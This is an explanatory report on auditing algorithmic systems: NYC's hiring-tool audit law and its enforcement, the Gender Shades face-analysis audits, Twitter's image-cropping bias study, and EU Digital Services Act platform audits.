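The auditor also warned that the rules give little guidance on which records to include. An auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said they would never do this, but readers of a published summary could not tell whether another auditor had.

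Some clients had not collected data on race or sex and believed their tools therefore could not be biased. The rules forbid auditors to guess this information, but interviewees said some auditors still inferred it from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is.

One auditor said that clients who received bad results went through something like the stages of grief. They first insisted that they must have supplied the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the finding. This suggests that an audit can change minds inside a company even if the company doesn't publish it.

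The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some only calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on how to reduce bias, or certified that someone else had carried out an audit properly. Two of those who offered preparation rejected the title of auditor because they thought an auditor should not give advice. Others saw no conflict between auditing and advising. Advice could be more profitable than the audit itself, as with the private audits that Schiff and colleagues studied. Some employers had another department of their own organisation do the audit and considered that department independent.

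### How the city enforced the law

The department relied on complaints to find employers that broke the law. This approach was weak because applicants who never receive a notice are unlikely to know that a tool has scored them. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The main results were these:

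| What the state auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| The department's reviews of published audits from 32 companies | The department had identified one problem; the state auditors identified at least 17 possible ones |
| Test calls to 311, the city's information line, about hiring tools | 75% never reached the department |
| How staff decided whether a company had complied | They had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office |

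The 17 problems are only possible violations. But the department and the state auditors looked at the same companies, so the choice of sample cannot explain the difference in their findings. The misdirected 311 calls are perhaps more serious, because a department that waits for complaints cannot treat a lack of them as a good sign if three quarters of callers end up in the wrong place.

The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. This is the problem of null compliance as the regulator encounters it. The department could have reduced it by asking employers directly about their tools, whereas outside researchers cannot compel employers to answer.

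The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to direct complaints to the right staff, train those staff, adopt written procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration would let officials see how much a recruiter relies on a score, which a published summary does not show.

The department's leadership has also changed, and its commissioner in 2026 is Sam Levine, who previously ran the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects more aggressive, data-driven investigations and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

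So far, the evidence of a tougher approach comes mainly from other areas. In September 2026 the city announced a record $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash for delivery workers (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026)). WilmerHale lists pricing and subscriptions alongside AI among the department's priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a broader city strategy for regulating how AI affects workers and consumers, and the council has ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees (New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026)). These plans may lead to better rules, but they don't help an applicant find out which employers are ignoring the existing one.

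### Pressure to improve, or a reason to stay silent

Under Local Law 144, a missing audit report may mean only that the employer has no covered tool, so an employer with a poor result can publish nothing and look like an employer without one. If every employer had to publish, disclosure could create pressure even without a pass mark. Applicants and journalists could treat a missing report as a sign of bad results, and employers with decent results would want to publish to avoid that suspicion.

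It may also have a financial reason to do so. Wright and colleagues calculate that a daily fine of $1,500 for a single continuing violation would total at most $547,500 a year. They argue that a discrimination case could cost much more, though in 2023 a tutoring company settled the first federal case about algorithmic hiring for $365,000, less than a year of maximum fines. The likelihood of each cost matters more than its size.

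Suppose an employer has an impact ratio of 0.70. It believes that publishing this figure would create a 1% chance of a $365,000 settlement, and that not publishing it would create a 0.1% chance of a full year's fines.

expected cost of publishing = 0.01 × $365,000 = $3,650

expected cost of silence = 0.001 × $547,500 = $547.50

In this comparison, staying silent costs the employer less than publishing. The two probabilities are invented, and the comparison leaves out legal fees and damage to the employer's reputation, both of which would probably make publishing look worse. But it also suggests that even infrequent enforcement could matter. With these figures, publishing becomes cheaper once the chance of a fine exceeds about 0.67%, or one in 150.

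There is some evidence that employers withhold bad results. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Interviewees also believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. One employer removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues could not establish why, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. They consider the high ratios in their sample consistent with selective publication, but cannot prove it.

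Publicity has also led some employers to give up the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had done so even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used such tools for jobs in New York. Dropping a tool removes any bias it added to hiring, but human recruiters discriminate too, so hiring may not become fairer.

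A pass mark would give the audits more force, and Wright and colleagues favour one even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. It would not be enough by itself, because an employer that expects to fail would have even more reason to claim an exemption, and an auditor who can choose which records to include could help a tool pass. A pass mark would work better alongside a broader definition of covered tools and a public register of audits. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool. The regulator could then question any employer with an unregistered tool, instead of searching hundreds of websites.

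Lawmakers can also ban the harm directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to notify people when they use it in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Someone still has to test the tools to find out whether employers are complying with the ban.

### The case for the law

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation whose staff took part in the auditor interviews, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a strong system of independent audits that made hiring fairer. Some auditors are more forgiving, and one told Groves and colleagues that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better".

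The law gave auditors a reason to develop common methods. Lam and colleagues wrote detailed audit criteria that combine the legal requirements with their experience of testing for bias and assessing ethical risk. They went beyond the required ratios because they consider statistics alone insufficient to prevent discrimination. The auditing firm Eticas.ai built software to automate the required tests, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes problems with data and metrics that other lawmakers could avoid. A small auditing profession is beginning to form. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing organisations in their sample, three of which (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports.

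Some employers also learned about their own tools. One auditor said clients had produced a single document describing their AI systems, which let staff outside the technical team discuss them. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure their results and ask whether they need the tools at all. None of the studies measured how often employers did this, and an employer that considers itself exempt has no reason to start such a review.

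The published data are the most concrete benefit. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting the reports, partly because employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. But they have released the results in a common format that other researchers can analyse, and they did not need a vendor's permission. Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern, by contrast, could audit pymetrics only because the company gave them its code and data.

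## Audits by outsiders and users of face analysis and Twitter's image cropping

Two of the best-known audits of AI were done by people who had no contract with the companies and no law like New York's to support them. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face analysis software that anyone could buy. In 2020 Twitter users tested how the site cropped photographs by posting pictures and looking at the results. Neither group could force a company to act, so both relied on publicity, and in both cases companies changed their products.

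### Gender Shades

Buolamwini found the problem by accident while working on an art installation as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. The installation used commercial face analysis software to track people's heads. The software was so unreliable for darker-skinned users that the team needed a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate it, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some found no face, and the rest got her gender wrong.

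In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three products on a large set of faces to measure how often the software failed and for whom, which one person's photographs cannot establish. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company whose software is called Face++. All three offered gender classification, which labels a face as male or female. The researchers had only black-box access, through the same online services that the companies offered to app developers.

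Existing collections of test photographs contained too few darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in one US government collection. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women held many seats. A dermatologist assigned each politician a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race because people in the same racial category can have very different skin colours.

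They then calculated the share of faces that each product labelled wrongly:

| Product (2017) | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Two of the products had error rates of about 47% for women with the darkest skin (type VI), close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

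The overall figures conceal most of this. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the test but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each product's errors. A less balanced test would have hidden the problem even better. If Microsoft's software had made errors at the same rates on a collection with the mix of people in the US government one, its overall error rate would have been:

(0.044 × 20.8%) + (0.160 × 6.0%) + (0.202 × 1.7%) + (0.594 × 0.0%) ≈ 2.2%

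A buyer who saw only that figure would have thought the product was nearly three times as accurate as it appeared on the new test, even though the software was the same.

Even if the African parliaments published worse photographs, photo quality did not fully explain the gap in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were sharp, evenly lit and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and nobody else. The researchers could not identify the cause because the companies had not disclosed their training data. Face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in that data may matter more than skin colour itself.

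The audit was independent in that no company had commissioned it, but Gebru, who did the work as a Stanford graduate student, had joined Microsoft's research division by the time it was published.

### What changed after publication

Buolamwini and Gebru followed a practice from computer security, where researchers privately warn a company about a flaw before publishing it. They sent the three companies a draft that named none of them in December 2017, and published the names in February 2018. A website, a video and coverage in *The New York Times* brought the findings to people who don't read conference papers.

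All three companies released new versions of their software: IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits, which they had not shared with any company, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two products, one from Amazon and one from Kairos, a small face recognition company.

| Company | Errors on darker women, 2017 | Errors on darker women, 2018 | Errors on lighter men, 2018 |
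|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

The three companies in the first audit had improved most for the group their software had served worst. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the improvement had not reduced accuracy elsewhere. Amazon's results in 2018 were similar to those of its competitors the year before.

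### Whether publicity was the cause

It is tempting to read the table as an experiment in which three companies received bad publicity and two did not. To measure the effect of publicity, however, a researcher would need to know how much the named companies would have improved anyway:

effect of naming = improvement at named companies − improvement they would have made without it

Results from the unnamed companies could provide an estimate of the last figure, but nobody tested their software in 2017. The data are consistent with Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women having been 50% that year, which would mean its software improved by about 19 points, as much as Microsoft's, without being part of the audit. They are also consistent with a rate of 31%, which would mean Amazon's software did not improve at all.

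Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon to the second audit because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos's chief executive, who described himself as a minority founder, took the findings seriously, yet the company's product still mislabelled more than one in five darker-skinned women. Perhaps companies do more when an audit names them than when they are only aware of the problem, although Kairos, as a small company, may also have had less money for new data.

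Ruchir Puri, a senior IBM engineer, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it wasn't "specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper. That would mean the work began in mid-2017, months before IBM received the draft. But Puri added that IBM had used the new model to address her questions directly, including her test. Both IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. Most likely, some improvement was coming anyway, and the audit changed the companies' priorities and how quickly they finished.

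Anyone could have assembled a similar set of portraits from the published description, so a company might have improved its results by tuning its software to official photographs of politicians, without making it much better in a dark shop or a crowded street. A second test on different faces would have helped to show whether this had happened.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the new results as soon as they appeared in January 2019. In *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition* (2019), Matt Wood, who ran the AI business at Amazon's cloud computing division, called the research and the press coverage of it misleading. He objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which estimates a feature such as age or gender from one picture, and drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which compares pictures to work out who someone is. ITIF,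 a US technology policy think tank, made the same complaint about journalists in its *Note to Press* (2019), saying the two were as different as "apple trees and apple sauce".

Labelling gender is a different task from identifying people, so an error rate of 31% in the first does not mean that police using Amazon's software would misidentify 31% of Black women, though a reader of the headlines could easily have thought so. But later evidence suggests that the researchers' worry was justified. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined 189 face recognition algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many were 10 to 100 times more likely to falsely match Asian and African American faces than white ones. Raji and colleagues point out in *Outsider Oversight* that NIST had not measured such differences in its regular tests of face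 recognition before *Gender Shades*.

The two sides also disagreed about confidence thresholds. Face recognition software gives each possible match a confidence score, and Amazon said police should ignore matches scoring below 99%. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used the software said it neither set nor used a threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. An auditor who follows the vendor's advice may therefore test the software differently from how customers use it.

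The choice of confidence threshold can greatly change an audit's result. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the *Gender Shades* test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, whereas the researchers had counted every answer.

Buolamwini replied that every system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, whatever its maker calls it. In *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (Buolamwini, 2019), she added that customers could abuse these services "regardless of accuracy". A few months later, in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019), she gave Congress an example of how facial analysis could harm people without identifying anyone. She cited a news investigation which found that IBM had given New York police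 tools to search video for people by skin tone and hair colour. More accurate software would make such searches more effective. She asked Congress to halt police adoption of the technology until there were rules for it.

Improving accuracy can cause a new harm. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) reports that IBM's contact with Buolamwini helped shape its new database of a million varied faces. IBM had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without giving the people in them a chance to consent.

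In April 2019 at least 25 prominent AI researchers, some of them at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, called on Amazon to stop selling its software to the police (Metz and Singer, 2019, *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology*). Amazon paused police use in June 2020, initially for a year. IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police forces until there was a federal law. All three decisions came during the mass protests for racial equality in the United States that month. The audits gave protesters and legislators figures to cite, but the companies did not give up customers until the protests put them under much greater pressure.

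### How Twitter users tested the cropping tool

Twitter's cropping tool selected which part of a photo to show when the whole photo would not fit in a user's feed. It used a model trained on data about where people look in images. The model gave each point a saliency score, which predicted how strongly that point would draw the eye. The tool then cropped the photo around the point with the highest score.

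In September 2020, Twitter users began posting long images with a light-skinned face at one end and a dark-skinned face at the other, to see which one Twitter's cropping tool would show. In several widely shared examples, it showed the light-skinned face. Other users complained that the tool cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their heads, and that users had no say in how their own photographs appeared.

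One user pointed out that a handful of examples could not prove a pattern. Another ran 92 trials with a standard set of research photographs and found that the cropping tool chose the Black face more often. Twitter needed to explain the tool's behavior, but users disagreed about what they had found.

### What Twitter's own team measured

Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), then investigated in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, using photographs of celebrities whose race and gender are recorded in the Wikidata database. They picked one person at random from each of two groups, such as white women and Black men, put the two photographs side by side, and recorded which person had the highest saliency score. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. If the model scored both groups alike, each would have the highest score about half the time.

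The model strongly favoured women over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over Black people. It favoured white women over Black men in 63.5% of comparisons. The ratio of the two groups' shares is 36.5 ÷ 63.5 = 0.57, well below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule would require if the tool were choosing job applicants. However, a bad crop harms a person much less than missing out on a job, and no comparable standard exists for photographs.

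Yee and colleagues also found a possible reason for the users' conflicting results. When they scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. The user who ran 92 trials had used photographs with white backgrounds, against which dark skin stands out more. Yee and colleagues consider contrast a plausible but unproven explanation and say that it would not excuse the disparity. They did not check whether the data on where people look was biased.

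Another cause was how the software used the scores. Suppose two people in a photograph have scores of 0.51 and 0.49. The model rates them as almost equally interesting, but the software shows the first person every time, even if thousands of people share the photograph. Yee and colleagues call this argmax bias, after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value.

They found much less support for the complaint about women's bodies. In 100 tall photographs of women and 100 of men, the tool cropped away from the head in at most three of each. The cause was usually a number on a sports shirt or a badge. The sample was small, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

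### Why Twitter removed the feature

Public complaints, rather than the measurements, first persuaded Twitter to act. The company promised to rely less on automatic cropping in October 2020, the month before Yee and colleagues collected their celebrity photographs. In May 2021 Twitter began showing most photographs uncropped to all users and stopped using the saliency model for those photographs.

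However, the study gave a better reason for removing the tool than the size of the disparity. Twitter could have tried to adjust the model until it favored each group half the time. Yee and colleagues argue that this would have left the main problem in place, because equal rates do not account for what a particular crop means. Cutting a Black man out of a photograph of two software engineers is different from cutting him out of a photograph of two criminals, and the model cannot distinguish between the two. Likewise, a woman whose head is cropped out of her photograph may reasonably feel demeaned, even if the software was only selecting the number on her shirt, because viewers do not know that.

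This damage is called representational harm. It comes from depictions that reinforce a group's low standing, rather than from decisions that deny someone a loan or a job. It is hard to measure, and an auditor who checks only selection rates will miss much of it. Yee and colleagues concluded that the person posting a photograph should decide how it looks.

They compared several ways to do that:

- The software could offer a few possible crops, which keeps some automation but may not include one that the user likes.
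- Users could choose the centre of the picture themselves, which gives them full control but takes effort for every photograph.
- Twitter could stop cropping, which is simple to build but makes very tall or wide pictures awkward to display.

Twitter chose something close to the last option. That choice was probably easier because the company was giving up a convenience rather than a source of income. Amazon faced a harder choice because it sold face analysis as a product.

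### The bias bounty

Software companies have long run bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders to report security flaws. In 2021 Twitter adapted the idea to ethical risk and offered prizes for finding harms in the cropping model, whose code it had published. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the model tended to score them higher when they looked slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned. Another prizewinner, Roya Pakzad, found that the model favoured Latin script over Arabic in pictures containing both.

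Twitter's team had tested for race and gender, so it could not have found these problems, and the users who posted pairs of faces had not found them either. But the entrants could test thousands of variations only because Twitter had already decided to publish the model. The users showed that people were upset and why, which a laboratory test could not have shown. They also raised the question of control, on which Twitter eventually based its decision about the tool.

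In a bounty, the company chooses which system outsiders may examine and which findings win. Twitter invited people to look for flaws in a model it had largely retired, which carried little risk to its business. Raji and colleagues mention Twitter among the companies that critics accuse of concentrating on fairness while drawing attention away from harder subjects such as privacy and misinformation. They suggest that a public body could run bounties instead and direct them at systems that have drawn repeated complaints. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that Buolamwini founded, has published a report on what bounties for algorithmic harms could learn from computer security.

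### How often outside audits change anything

These cases are famous partly because they had consequences, so they are a poor guide to what an outside auditor should expect. For *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies and related papers from 2018 to 2022, and reviewed work by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, regulators and consultancies. They looked for concrete consequences, such as a redesigned or recalled product, a new company policy or a legal ban. Only some of the audits had led to such consequences, which the researchers describe as fairly uncommon. Their academic sample came from computing conferences and left out economics and sociology journals, which also publish some audit studies.

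Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: discovering a possible harm, choosing a standard, measuring performance, and communicating the result to people who can use it. Academics are trained mainly to measure performance. Buolamwini's work covered all four stages, from a failure she had experienced herself to her testimony to Congress. In the Twitter case, users discovered and publicised the harm, and employees with access to the model measured it.

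Both audits also named a product that the company could fix. A paper about bias in face analysis in general would have given Microsoft, IBM and Megvii no particular reason to respond, and each could have assumed the problem lay with the others. Buolamwini and Gebru tested the competitors side by side, which gave each company a reason to worry about being the last to improve.

### What uninvited auditors need

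Both audits were unusually easy for outsiders to do, because developers could already send photographs to the face analysis products and any Twitter user could upload a picture. Outsiders can't test most systems that score benefit claimants or job applicants this way. They have to persuade the company to cooperate, as Bommasani and colleagues did before studying pymetrics' applicants, or collect data without its consent.

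Auditors who collect data without a company's consent can face legal trouble. Raji and colleagues describe how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were collecting data on its advertisements from volunteers. The German group AlgorithmWatch faced legal threats over its study of Instagram, and Clearview AI subpoenaed campaign groups that had investigated it. US researchers have also worried that copying data from a website against its terms of use could break a federal anti-hacking law. Even a company with a weak case can frighten off a graduate student or a small charity, because neither can afford a long lawsuit.

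Raji and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors only if they follow professional rules. An auditor who sold a company's secrets to a competitor, for example, could lose their accreditation. Professional rules would separate research from snooping more fairly than a website's terms of use, which the company being audited writes.

Protection for auditors is of limited use if they can't get access to the systems they audit. Companies often refuse to share data because it is confidential, but auditors in finance, medicine and food safety routinely see confidential material. NIST tests face recognition software through a special connection that lets companies keep their models private. Raji and colleagues, who regard lack of access as the most serious weakness in AI auditing, would extend vetted access of this kind to journalists, law firms and campaign groups. EU law on large platforms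 reserves its data access for researchers. Auditors can also lose access when a company withdraws a product. IBM shut down its service when it left the face recognition market, so nobody can now test whether the last version worked any better for darker-skinned women.

Finally, audited companies need to be required to respond. Megvii, Microsoft and IBM chose to act on *Gender Shades*, but Amazon disputed the follow-up audit. Raji and colleagues recommend a national system for reporting harms from algorithms, an oversight board for auditors, and a public register with at least a summary of every audit. A register would also let later auditors check whether companies had made the repairs they promised. After Facebook said it would stop discrimination in job and housing advertisements, repeated outside audits found that the discrimination continued.

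A reporting system that relied only on complaints would have the same weakness as New York's enforcement of its hiring law. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely than others to report problems such as bad streets to their city. Twitter's users, by contrast, could see the faulty crop on their own screens and had a large audience for their complaints.

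## Yearly audits of online platforms under EU law

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services in the European Union to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor access to their systems and data, and publish the report with their response to any criticism. When Buolamwini and Gebru tested face analysis software, by contrast, they could not see how it worked, and the companies had no duty to answer them. DSA audits are commissioned audits, since the services choose and pay their auditors. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) cites Claire Pershan, who described them for the Mozilla Foundation as "cooperative" rather than adversarial.

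The yearly audit requirement applies to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and enforces the rules against them. It had designated 28 by the end of August 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Nearly half of the companies that run them are not American, as Peers (2026) points out in *Digital Services Act*. These include the companies behind TikTok, the fashion retailer Zalando and several pornography sites.

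### How the audits reach AI

Much of what the auditors examine is AI, although the DSA is not an AI law. Recommender systems select which posts, videos or products each user sees. Platforms must explain the main factors these systems use and offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user. They must also publish accuracy figures for the automated tools they use to moderate content.

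The broadest duties are in Articles 34 and 35. Every year, a platform must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate, public health and children, and then take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must consider how its recommender systems, moderation and advertising affect those risks.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that generative AI now appears throughout these assessments. Google added to its assessment the risk that people will turn to AI when they are thinking about suicide. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it is unclear how many it missed. X acknowledged that AI makes fake sexual images cheaper to produce. It treated this mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere, although the Commission was investigating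 whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had produced such images.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first time it had applied these rules to an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). A newly designated service's first audit period begins four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor must finish within a year of the period's start, so ChatGPT's first audit report is due around the end of 2027. This audit is separate from the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for some high-risk systems.

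### From choosing an auditor to publishing the report

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the procedure. Before hiring an auditor, the platform must check that the firm is independent and has the necessary expertise. The firm must not have sold the platform related services, such as advice on its internal controls or a one-off test of its moderation software. The platform may still hire a firm that audits its accounts. The DSA also limits how long a firm can keep auditing the same platform.

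The platform must give the auditor access to data, staff, premises and test environments, and must not influence the auditor's choice of methods. The platform and the auditor sign a contract, which the auditor attaches to the report. Readers can therefore check what the auditor agreed to do, which they could not do with ORCAA's report on HireVue.

The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. To decide how much testing this requires, the auditor first estimates the audit risk, meaning the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion. Audit risk has three parts. Inherent risk comes from the nature of the service, control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss a problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors often multiply them:

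audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor puts the inherent risk that a video platform fails to protect children at 80% and the control risk at 50%. To keep the audit risk to 5%, the auditor needs tests with a detection risk of at most 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50) = 12.5%. If the platform's own checks were useless, the limit would fall to 6.25%, and the auditor would have to test more thoroughly. The Commission requires auditors to analyse all three risks but not to calculate them. Auditors would probably struggle to find such percentages for damage to public debate.

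For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- "positive" if the platform complied;
- "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the platform used;
- "negative" if it did not comply.

The auditor then gives an overall opinion using the same three labels. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so even a careful platform is likely to receive one. If a platform had 100 obligations and an independent 98% chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting them all would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations, though some apply only to certain kinds of service.

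When the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes and a timetable. The platform then has one month to write an audit implementation report. It can refuse a recommendation, but it has to give reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The platform publishes both reports within three months of the end of the audit. It may remove confidential information from the public versions, but not from those it sends to regulators.

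### What the auditors found

The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. Many of these firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. The other two auditors were FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia and also produces many of New York's hiring audits.

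Most overall audit opinions have been negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports negative opinions for 16 of 19 services (84%) in 2024. *From regulation to reality*, by KPMG's van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, gives 18 of 19, probably because it counts as negative two reports that the KPMG analysis classed as having no overall opinion. In 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion. The adult site Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The Chinese marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published a report by December 2025.

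The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. In 2025 they varied widely:

| What the platform must do | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what it decided (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Publish full figures on content moderation (Article 15(1)) | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Protect children (Article 28(1)) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
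| Explain its recommender systems (Article 27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were most critical on duties they could easily check, such as sending a notice. They seldom failed a platform on the vaguer duties to assess and reduce risk, and more often recommended better documentation.

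KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, describes a "steady improvement" because the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Four services were also new in 2025, and X had replaced its most critical auditor. The platforms' results are also not fully comparable. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform, but its auditor judged whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each judgement once for every obligation in the article.

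Some platforms had not published their 2026 reports by 1 December. In one available report, FTI found for the second year running that Pornhub did not comply with its duty to protect children. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected the argument. The repeated finding suggests that a negative conclusion alone may not lead a platform to change its practices.

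### A finding against X, and what X did about it

FTI's first audit of X was the only one in 2024 to reach negative conclusions on assessing and reducing systemic risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes the findings and X's response.

FTI audited X against Article 34(2), which requires a platform to assess how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data influence each risk. FTI found basic gaps in all four areas. X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data separately, but did not produce the assessment. FTI also examined X's policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, while FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up could increase risk. FTI concluded that X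 had not complied with Article 34(2).

In its implementation report, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations. It argued that the law was unclear, that the Commission was already investigating the same obligations, and that the Commission might reach a different view from FTI's. X could still have produced the missing assessment despite that possibility.

X then hired a different auditor, BDO, for 2025. BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations that the Commission was investigating, and its other conclusions were all positive or positive with comments. It still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. This seems inconsistent with the Commission's rules, which allow a negative overall opinion only if the auditor has found a breach of at least one obligation.

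X was free to change auditors, and regular changes can protect auditors' independence. But a platform that can replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one has considerable influence over the next report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses ways to keep the company that pays from choosing the evaluator.

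### Judging risks without agreed benchmarks

Financial auditors are used to checking controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors. For example, they can examine how a bank looks for suspicious payments without reviewing every payment. Zornetta considers this a possible model for auditing platforms, but notes that financial auditing standards took decades to develop and that platforms do not report their figures in the same way.

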